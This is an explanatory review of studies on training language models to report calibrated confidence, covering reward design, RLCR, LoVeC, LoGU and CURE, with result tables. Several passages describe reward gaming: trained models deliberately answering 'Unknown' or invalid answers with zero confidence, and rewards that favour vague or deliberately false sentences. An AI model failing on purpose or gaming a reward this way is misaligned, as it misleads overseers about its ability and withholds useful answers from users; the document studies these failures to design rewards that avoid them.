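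Adding a correctness reward prevents a model from failing on purpose only if the reward is large enough. Suppose a right answer with stated confidence c earns 1 + ln c and a wrong one earns ln(1 − c). A model that tries to answer correctly and honestly reports a 60% chance of success averages −0.07, which is worse than the 0 it would earn by deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence. Honest effort earns more only when the chance of success is above about 65%. If the reward is correctness minus twice the squared error of the stated confidence, that threshold is 50%.

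Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid the problem. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A reward is safe from gaming if and only if, for some function k(c) that is never negative,

f′(c) = k(c)(1 − c) and g′(c) = −k(c)c,

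and a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence.

The slope equations make honesty optimal because, if the model raises c slightly above p, the expected gain when it is right cancels the expected loss when it is wrong, so no small change helps. The condition at the lowest confidence makes trying to answer correctly worthwhile, because an honest model's average reward grows with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), and this gap is smallest at the lowest confidence.

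RLCR meets the conditions with k = 2, but only barely, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at a confidence of 0. The ordinary reward of 1 or 0 also meets them, with k = 0. It gives the model no reason to answer wrongly, but it doesn't depend on the stated confidence. Honesty is the only best choice if k is above 0 everywhere.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards on two sets of mathematics problems, Big-Math and DeepMath, and two sets of open-ended questions. HotpotQA supplies passages that contain the answer. For the modified version, the researchers removed two passages at random, which made some questions much harder. The table shows accuracy after training.

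| Reward | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, medium | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness and twice the squared error | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
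| RLCR | 31.2% | 38.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |

On modified HotpotQA, the model gave up mostly on hard questions, where gaming the reward gains it the most. With the squared-error penalty doubled, it lost about 16% of its accuracy on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same rewards did almost no damage on ordinary HotpotQA.

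Damani and colleagues saw the same contrast with the logarithmic score. Their model kept an accuracy of 59.5% on HotpotQA, but on an artificial task of predicting the next draw from an unknown lottery with five outcomes, it learned to give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time. A reward that encourages gaming may therefore cause no visible problems until the questions are hard.

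Meeting the conditions does not guarantee good accuracy either. One of Tan and colleagues' safe rewards, a hybrid of the squared error and the logarithmic score, cut accuracy on the medium DeepMath problems from 39.4% to 22.6%. The conditions describe the best policy under a reward, which training may not find.

When training stops short of the optimum, the model's confidence also depends on whether the reward penalises overconfidence or underconfidence more. Tan and colleagues built safe rewards of both kinds, and the trained models mostly erred in the direction their reward penalised less. The exception was a Qwen3 model on DeepMath, which produced many badly formatted answers.

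### What RLCR changes

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence level. They used GRPO with 32 sampled responses to each question. They trained one version on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions with short free-form answers. Each question came with eight passages, including both, one or neither of the two needed to answer it. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

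They compared RLCR with training on correctness alone, and with a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. The last three columns below are averages over six other datasets for the HotpotQA versions and five for the mathematics versions. Both groups of datasets include open trivia and multiple-choice questions.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
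|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA: correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: correctness, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics: correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
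| Mathematics: correctness, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the kind of question it was trained on. Its large lead over correctness training in reporting confidence is less impressive than it looks, because the correctness-trained model was never trained to state a confidence. After training on HotpotQA, that model gave nearly every answer a confidence above 0.9, so its AUROC of 0.50 is unsurprising.

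The classifier is a fairer comparison. RLCR was only slightly better on HotpotQA, and on mathematics the classifier was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's clearest advantage was in separating them on other datasets, especially after training on HotpotQA. It also needs only one model.

Calibration varied widely across the datasets in these averages. The HotpotQA version had an ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.34 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where it got only 12% right. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it got 91% right and still had an ECE of 0.30, which means it was badly underconfident. Correctness training did better there, with an ECE of 0.09, because it made the model nearly certain of every answer, which happened to match the high accuracy.

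One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The right answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained for correctness gave another name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but its analysis noted that the person was not well known in oceanography, and it then reported 25% confidence. RLCR did not prevent the error, but the low confidence would have given a reader reason to doubt the answer.

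Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. The model trained for correctness had an ECE of 0.37, which fell only to 0.34 when it wrote an analysis.

For mathematics, the researchers also tried a short supervised training run on 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, before RLCR. This raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, matching the classifier. But accuracy on other datasets fell to 43.8%, partly because the model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number instead. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt raised accuracy there to 49.8%.

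The gains varied with the starting model. After RLCR on HotpotQA questions, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.38 after correctness training. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36. Both models had an AUROC of only 0.58 on HotpotQA, so OLMo's confidence was much better calibrated but still not very good at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On other datasets, AUROC was higher, at 0.65 for OLMo and 0.71 for Qwen.

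RLCR models can also give inconsistent confidences. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to a HotpotQA question, the confidences of the different answers added up to about 1, as they should when only one can be right. On unfamiliar datasets, the sums were often above 1. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the model to give several answers in one response, each with its own confidence. Given a patient's symptoms, for example, the model might list tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. For questions with one right answer, the reward also enforces a total of at most 1. Training this way produced more correct diagnoses in each set of three, but the first diagnosis was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR.

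An RLCR model can be made to abstain whenever its stated confidence falls below a cut-off. Arora and colleagues compared this approach with their own method on mathematics, using Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Their method gave more correct answers at a lower error rate. Training a model directly to decide when to answer may therefore work better if that is the only aim, provided the training doesn't collapse.

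### From mathematics to factual questions

Wu and colleagues used the same reward formula to train Qwen3-4B on mathematics, then tested the model on mathematics and SimpleQA's open-ended questions. They also tested a confidence estimate that comes from a second network rather than from what the model writes. Their training algorithm, PPO, uses this network, called a critic, to predict the reward. When the reward is correctness, the critic's prediction at the end of an answer estimates the chance that the answer is right.

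The table gives accuracy, a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't use bins, and AUROC. BeyondAIME is a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two much larger models from 2025, had no extra training and stated their confidence when asked.

| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
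| Trained to state confidence | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 0.06 | 0.88 | 3.1% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.43 | 0.70 | 54.5% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

On mathematics, the small trained model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than either large model did. Some of this skill carried over to factual questions, where AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 even though training had taught the model no new facts.

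Its calibration on SimpleQA remained poor, with an error of 0.46 at an accuracy of 5.8%, which suggests that its average confidence was about 50%. Wu and colleagues describe its calibration as on a par with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but Grok 4's error was clearly lower, at 0.31. The critic was the best calibrated on BeyondAIME but much worse on SimpleQA, so good calibration in the training domain only weakly predicts calibration elsewhere.

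### Adding confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, therefore have the model state two numbers, a confidence a in its answer and a confidence r in its reasoning. They start from the RLCR reward and subtract a penalty:

- λ₁(a − r)² if the answer is right, which pulls the two numbers together;
- λ₂r² if the answer is wrong, which punishes confidence in reasoning that led to an error.

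The models were trained on mathematics and tested on six other datasets, three of factual questions and three of reasoning tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, average ECE on these six was 0.16 with RL-ARC and 0.20 with RLCR, while AUROC was 0.54 with both. For Qwen3-8B, ECE was 0.17 with RL-ARC and 0.22 with RLCR, and AUROC was 0.69 with RL-ARC and 0.66 with RLCR. RL-ARC was also slightly more accurate than RLCR with both models.

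The lower ECE may come partly from a general push towards caution. A calculation that is not in their paper shows that the combined reward is no longer proper. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of about 0.48. Lowering confidence helps on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident, but it would make an already calibrated model underconfident.

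Lee and Lee's own tests of the two penalties on Qwen2.5-7B support the same conclusion. Using only the penalty on wrong answers gave the lowest ECE, 0.15, but an AUROC of 0.53, slightly below RLCR's. Using only the penalty on right answers gave the highest AUROC, 0.55, and an ECE of 0.21. Neither penalty made much difference to how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

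### Models that start with only high numbers

A model can learn a behaviour from a reward only if it sometimes produces that behaviour. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence that three open models stated on mathematics problems before any calibration training. Each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses, and stated high confidence even for wrong answers.

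This slows learning because the push towards a given number is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model says 0.9 in 99% of its responses and 0.3 in the other 1%. By their formula, the push towards 0.3 is about 25 times weaker than if the model said each number half the time.

During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model kept reporting a few high confidence values and mostly shifted between them. However, the trained model's average AUROC over eight mathematics benchmarks was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the starting model. Its confidence still responded weakly to difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on one benchmark than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

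Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each response is the average of the success rate on that question and the response's own grade (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the responses are right, the target is 0.8 for the right ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones. The researchers then choose the same number of responses for each target value, so that the model practises reporting both low and high confidence. The model learns to report confidence from all of these responses, but it learns reasoning only from the right ones.

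They tested this with RLCR, Rewarding Doubt and three other methods, all on Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics. Rewarding Doubt here adjusts only the confidence of a model already trained for correctness. The general benchmarks are eight other datasets, mostly questions with short free-form answers. Each cell gives the result without CalibSFT, then with it.

| Method | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
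|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 → 0.14 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.17 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

CalibSFT improved every average, and accuracy also rose slightly. On the general benchmarks, it improved calibration more than discrimination. Without CalibSFT, Rewarding Doubt was better calibrated than RLCR on those benchmarks, which suggests that a calibration-only reward can work well if it can't affect the answers.

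The supervised stage was not enough by itself. Without reinforcement learning afterwards, it cut ECE on the general benchmarks from 0.47 to 0.25 but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

All of these studies trained open models with at most 8 billion parameters. They don't show whether such rewards would work as well in the far larger models that companies deploy, or whether any company already trains with them.

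## How is confidence trained in long answers?

The training methods so far mostly attach one confidence score to one short answer, but a longer text mixes true and false claims. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for biographies of people on Wikipedia, and the average biography contained 17.7 correct claims and 27.9 incorrect ones. A single confidence score of 0.39 would match the share of correct claims, but a reader wouldn't know whether to trust the birth date or the list of awards.

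### Passages, sentences and claims

A score for the whole passage, like the one Krishnan and colleagues use when they test UA-CLM on biographies, can help decide whether to show the passage, but it can't identify the errors within it.

Scoring each claim separately is the most precise option, but splitting the text into claims takes extra time and can introduce errors, as it does in grading.

Scoring whole sentences doesn't require splitting them, and each score can appear next to the sentence it describes. However, a sentence can be partly right, so its score can be as ambiguous as one for a whole text.

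### Can token probabilities find the errors?

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, tested whether token probabilities could already be used to identify wrong claims, which would leave little need for special training. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 200 prompts from LongFact, a set of open-ended prompts in 38 subject areas, then split the answers into claims and checked each one with Google searches. This gave 2,394 correct claims and 223 wrong ones. They used all the wrong claims and an equal number of correct ones.

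The average probability and entropy of a claim's tokens were not reliably better than guessing. Neither were measures that used only the claim's least certain tokens, or only tokens belonging to entities such as names. The proposed explanation is that token probabilities also depend on wording, and a longer claim can be worded in more ways.

The result may depend on the subject. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) scored each claim written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by combining its token probabilities. AUROC was 0.69 on biographies, but 0.59 on LongFact and 0.54 on FactBench, another set of factual prompts. Biographies cover both famous and obscure people, so token probabilities may partly reflect how much the model has learned about the person.

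In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) studied hallucinations in individual entities, which are smaller units than claims. Their dataset, HalluEntity, labels each entity in a text as hallucinated or not. They tested uncertainty scores across 17 models and found that scores based on individual token probabilities flagged too many entities as hallucinated. Methods that took the context into account did better but were still far from ideal.

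Detectors trained on graded claims are more accurate. Qin and colleagues compared several on balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

| Method | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a probability | 53.4% | 56.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT: compare with 20 more sampled answers | 69.1% | 71.9% |
| Ask the model "True or False?" | 69.9% | 72.3% |
| Ask the same after written reasoning | 74.9% | 74.8% |
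| Train a probe on the activations | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| Fine-tune the model to answer "True" or "False" | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| RATE-FT | 79.6% | 80.9% |

RATE-FT extends fine-tuning by adding a written reason after each verdict in the training data and turning each claim into a question that the model also learns to answer correctly. Fine-tuning with a similar amount of extra data, made by paraphrasing the claims, reached only 76.8% on LongFact, so more data alone doesn't explain the gain. At test time, the detector uses only the probability of its first token and needs no searches.

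Balanced accuracy makes these detectors look more useful than they would be on ordinary text. In the first experiment, only 8.5% of the LongFact claims were wrong before the researchers balanced the numbers of correct and wrong claims. At that rate, if a detector caught 80% of wrong claims and flagged 20% of correct ones, about 73% of its flags would be false alarms.

### LoVeC: a score after every sentence

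*LOVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, instead of having a separate detector check the claims afterward. Asked about stiff person syndrome, one trained model gave an 8 to a correct description of the muscle spasms, a 4 to the false claim that a lack of dopamine causes the disease, and a 2 to the false claim that doctors treat it with antibiotics.

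Training starts with a supervised stage that teaches the format. A fact-checking model rates the accuracy of each sentence from 0 to 10, using evidence such as a Wikipedia page or search results. The researchers compared GPT-4o's ratings of 312 sentences with those of two people. The rank correlation was 0.88 between GPT-4o and the human average, and 0.91 between the two people.

The model then goes through one of two kinds of further training. In the GRPO version, it writes several scored answers to each question, and the reward for a sentence is based on

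f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c),

where f is the fact-checker's rating and c is the model's score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For a mostly false sentence with f = 0.2, this gives −0.50 if the model's score is 0.2, −0.69 if it is 0.5, and −1.86 if it is 0.9. Calling GPT-4o throughout training would cost too much, so the fact-checker here is a frozen copy of the model itself, which also gets the evidence.

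The DPO version trains on pairs of answers prepared in advance. Both answers in a pair contain the same sentences, with the fact-checker's ratings as scores in the better answer and different scores chosen at random in the worse one. DPO needs no fact-checking during training, but it treats a score that is off by one the same as a score that is off by nine.

Zhang and colleagues test the models in two ways. In free-form tagging, a model writes its own text and scores it, as it would in use. But each model writes different sentences, some easier to judge than others. In iterative tagging, every method scores the same fixed text, one sentence at a time.

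They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B on WildHallu, a set of questions about topics from real chatbot conversations. They tested on 792 other WildHallu questions, 183 biographies and long answers about PopQA subjects. They mainly compared against LUQ, which samples additional answers and measures how well they agree with each sentence. The table shows Llama's results on fixed text. ECE is adapted to ratings between 0 and 1, and "rank" is the Spearman correlation between confidence and the fact-checker's rating.

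| Method | WildHallu: ECE | Rank | Biographies: ECE | Rank | PopQA: ECE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| LUQ | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Supervised stage only | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

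Both versions of LoVeC were much better calibrated than LUQ but only slightly better at ranking sentences. A curve fitted to graded sentences could probably remove much of LUQ's calibration error. Prompting alone gave a low ECE on WildHallu but could barely rank sentences there.

LoVeC's clearest advantage over LUQ is speed. It scored the WildHallu test set about 20 times faster on the same graphics card because it writes the answer and its scores in one pass, while LUQ has to generate and compare several answers. The two methods also seem to detect different errors. Averaging LUQ's scores with those of LoVeC's DPO version raised the rank correlation on Llama's biographies from 0.67 to 0.73, but worsened ECE from 0.06 to 0.18.

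When Llama scored its own text, the GRPO version's rank correlation on WildHallu was higher (0.63 instead of 0.57), but its ECE was worse (0.08 instead of 0.03). Since the sentences differ, we can't tell whether the model scores its own writing more accurately or wrote sentences that were easier to score. Averaging the scores over each fixed text gave a correlation of 0.73, so unreliable texts were easier to find than unreliable sentences.

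The results were less consistent with Gemma, whose GRPO version had an ECE of 0.18 on fixed PopQA texts, worse than LUQ's 0.15. LoVeC also generalized only partly to short answers. On TriviaQA, the Llama models reached an AUROC of 0.69 with GRPO and 0.71 with DPO, compared with 0.86 for Rewarding Doubt, which was trained on TriviaQA.

Some errors still get high scores. When asked about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a US Supreme Court case on scientific testimony, the DPO model gave an 8 to the false claim that the ruling assigned the evaluation of experts to a panel of court-appointed scientists. The last sentence of the model's answer, which correctly described the trial judge as the gatekeeper, scored 10.

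### Linguistic calibration: what can a reader forecast?

Another approach judges a text by the forecasts readers can make from it. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Suppose a clinical report gives one disease a 60% probability and mentions two alternatives. A doctor who relies on the report should then also give that disease a probability of about 60%, and across many such forecasts, the predicted disease should be present about 60% of the time.

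This definition doesn't require deciding which claims to count. It also lets the model express confidence in any form, including percentages, phrases such as "I believe", and lists of alternatives. But the same text could be calibrated for one reader and not for another.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages, using questions from TriviaQA. They turned each question into a request for a paragraph, such as a paragraph about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel.

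1. The base model wrote several paragraphs for each request, and Claude 2 merged them into one summary. Claims that appeared in most of the paragraphs got high confidence, and rarer ones got less. The base model then trained on these summaries.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to answer the original question. One small model listed the possible answers in the paragraph, and another gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, minus a penalty if the probabilities didn't add up to 1.

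For comparison, they trained another Llama 2 7B with reinforcement learning to write paragraphs containing the right answer, without any statements of confidence. The table gives accuracy and ECE for a simulated reader on TriviaQA, and ECE for human readers on the same dataset. It also gives both measures for individual claims in biographies, which the models had not trained on. Readers were told to ignore what they already knew.

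| Training | TriviaQA: accuracy | ECE | ECE, human readers | Biographies: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.3% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 39.9% | 0.60 |
| Summaries | 61.0% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 44.5% | 0.30 |
| Summaries, then reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 46.8% | 0.27 |

The correctness-only model is a weak baseline because its text expresses no doubt, so its ECE is its error rate. The comparison between the last two rows is more informative. Reinforcement learning improved calibration beyond what the summaries achieved, and human readers confirmed the simulated result. The forecasts were less well calibrated on less familiar questions, with an ECE of 0.21 for science exams and 0.34 for biomedicine. Band and colleagues report no AUROC, but their plots for TriviaQA show a wide range of confidences that roughly track accuracy.

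### LoGU: marking what the model doesn't know

In LoGU (long-form generation with uncertainty), the model either states a claim or says it is unsure, as in "I am not sure when she was born". It does not express degrees of confidence.

Yang and colleagues build the training data from a model's own answers. GPT-4o splits each answer into claims, checks them against Wikipedia or search results, rewrites some of the wrong ones as statements of uncertainty, and reassembles the answer. The researchers first train the model on these corrected answers, then use DPO to train it to prefer the corrected answer to the original, and the original to a version that expresses doubt about correct claims and keeps the wrong ones.

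In biographies written by Llama3-8B, the share of claims stated as fact that were correct rose from 51.9% to 58.5% after the first training stage and to 71.4% after DPO. The number of wrong claims per biography fell from 20.4 to 4.8. Prompting alone raised the share to 60.6% at best.

To check whether the doubts were justified, the researchers turned each one into a short question, such as "When was she born?", and counted the doubt as justified if the model answered wrongly. By this measure, 70.9% of Llama's doubts in biographies were justified, compared with 47.5% on LongFact, so more than half of its LongFact doubts were about things the model could answer. But only 14.5% of the claims in its original LongFact answers were wrong, so the doubts still tended to fall on its weaker points.

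### CURE: confidence in each claim

In Liu and Wang's method, CURE, the model reasons about the question, lists candidate claims, and gives each a confidence from 0 to 1. A program removes claims whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, and the model writes its final answer from the rest. Because the model lists the claims itself, nobody has to split the text into claims afterwards.

The training has three stages. The first teaches the format and uses reinforcement learning to keep claims relevant and checkable. The second uses DPO on pairs of answers that make the same claims, with the confidences in the preferred answer corrected to fit a fact-checker's verdicts. The third uses GRPO to make the claims more accurate, without rewarding or penalising the tokens that express confidence.

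Liu and Wang separated confidence from accuracy in training because using a single reward for both worked poorly. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with a single reward, about 95% of its confidence scores were above 0.9. As the model's claims became more accurate, high confidence was likely to be rewarded for almost any claim. GRPO also compares whole answers that make different claims, so the differences in reward mostly reflected which claims were right and gave little information about the confidence scores. The table shows results on FactBench.

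| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| Stage 1, then one GRPO reward for accuracy and confidence | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.620 |
| Stage 1, then GRPO for confidence only | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.602 |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.648 |
| Stages 1, 2 and 3 | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 |

The second stage, which Liu and Wang call calibration optimisation, left ECE on FactBench essentially unchanged but improved AUROC. The finished model was better than the original at telling right claims from wrong ones on FactBench and LongFact. On biographies it was slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.69 for the original model's token probabilities, and its ECE rose from 0.12 to 0.19.

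LoVeC's success with GRPO seems to contradict these results. LoVeC's reward depends almost entirely on the confidence scores, while CURE's combined reward gives accuracy equal weight. This difference can't fully explain the conflict, because GRPO for confidence alone also failed to raise AUROC in Liu and Wang's experiment. The two studies also used different models, fact-checkers and units of text, so comparing them doesn't show which training method is better.

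### Can a model score well by writing vaguer text?

A model can avoid mistakes by writing "She was an influential scientist" instead of naming a prize and a year. A fact-checker will accept the vague sentence, and the model can safely give it full confidence.

A calculation from the published reward code shows that LoVeC's reward favours such sentences. A sentence that is certain to be true earns 33.1 points with a confidence score of 10, including a small bonus for accuracy. A specific sentence with a 60% chance of being entirely right, and otherwise entirely wrong, earns an average of 28.0 with an honest score of 6. Even a deliberately false sentence earns 31.6 with a score of 0, so a model could game the reward in the way Tan and colleagues describe.

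Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in Llama's WildHallu answers. Average length went from 134 words before any training to 131 after GRPO, and the average accuracy rating went from 0.72 to 0.73. Vocabulary stayed about as varied after GRPO and became slightly less varied after DPO. These checks make deliberate errors unlikely, but they could miss vaguer answers, because a vague sentence can be just as long as a specific one. The test on fixed text is a stronger control, because the model can't change the sentences it scores.

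Linguistic calibration's reward discourages leaving out the answer. If the paragraph about the boy in the apple barrel never names *Treasure Island*, the reader can't give that answer much probability, and the reward is low. This applies only to the fact that the question asks about. The biography test has no such question, and Band and colleagues noticed that their models made more claims there that were less precise but still correct, which raised accuracy. In one example, the model gave 75% confidence to a claim about which Formula 1 teams had employed the designer Rory Byrne, but stated with certainty that he had profoundly influenced the sport's cars.

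LoGU uses GPT-4o to exclude vague doubts, such as being unsure about someone's "early life", from the score for justified doubts. Yang and colleagues also count the claims that remain after training, which shows how much was lost as accuracy rose. Each table cell gives Mistral-7B's average per answer before training, then after both stages.

| Dataset | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Doubts after training |
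|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 5.4 |
| WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 4.5 |

In biographies, the model made 21 fewer wrong claims but expressed doubt only 6 times, so it must have left out most of its former errors without comment. That suits a reader who wants few mistakes. On LongFact, however, it made 2.5 fewer wrong claims but also 6.6 fewer correct ones. Human raters found the answers most helpful when the target share of claims expressing doubt in the training data was 20%, and less helpful when it was 60%.

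CURE has the most direct control against omissions. Liu and Wang measured recall on FactRBench, which lists the facts a good answer should contain, and found that CURE could be more accurate than the original model without losing much recall. The balance between accuracy and recall depends on a fixed penalty applied to every claim, right or wrong, in the third stage. At the chosen penalty of 0.6, a claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. At a penalty of 1, a correct claim adds nothing to the reward and a wrong one subtracts a point, so making more claims cannot raise the reward, and recall fell.

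However, the accuracy of CURE's biographies rose from 49.2% to 64.7% during the second stage, even though the two answers in each training pair made the same claims and differed only in confidence and the reasoning behind it. That stage was not designed to teach new facts, so the model probably moved to safer claims. Recall on FactRBench doesn't measure how much information the biographies lost as a result.

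## Does better calibration by itself help detect hallucinations?

Better calibration does not necessarily make wrong answers easier to find. In the extreme case, the model described earlier that is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day is trivially calibrated.

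ECE can't flag a new answer as wrong, because it describes a whole set of answers that someone has already graded. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless recommends it as a remedy for a weakness of entropy, which misses errors that a model repeats with high certainty. ECE can show that a model makes many such errors, because accuracy among its confident answers will be lower than its confidence.

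### Rescaling keeps the ranking

Suppose a model gives four answers with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90, and only the first and third are correct. With ten bins of equal width, all four fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.95 and accuracy is 0.50. The ECE is therefore 0.45.

The two right answers have confidences of 0.99 and 0.95, and the two wrong answers have 0.97 and 0.90. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives four pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.95 and 0.97, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

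Rescaling the four scores to 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47 lowers the ECE to 0.02 and the Brier score from 0.44 to 0.24. The order hasn't changed, so the AUROC is still 0.75. Someone with time to check only the two least confident answers would still check the same two and find one of the two errors.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that rescaling confidence scores without changing their order, as temperature scaling does, leaves discrimination unchanged. This applies to scores that have already been computed, but changing the temperature at which a model samples its answers can improve discrimination, as Lamb and colleagues found, because it changes the answers themselves.

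### The two parts of the Brier score

The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination, but a little algebra separates them. Suppose a share wₖ of the answers has confidence pₖ, and a fraction qₖ of those answers is right. Right answers have a squared error of (1 − pₖ)² and wrong ones pₖ², so the average at this confidence level is

qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ).

The first term on the right is the calibration error. The second remains even when confidence equals accuracy, as long as the level contains both right and wrong answers. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) then averages over all levels and rewrites the second term using the overall accuracy ȳ:

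Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The middle sum, called resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels and is the part that matters for detection. It doesn't contain pₖ, so assigning better numbers to the same levels can't raise it. The last term depends only on how often the model is right.

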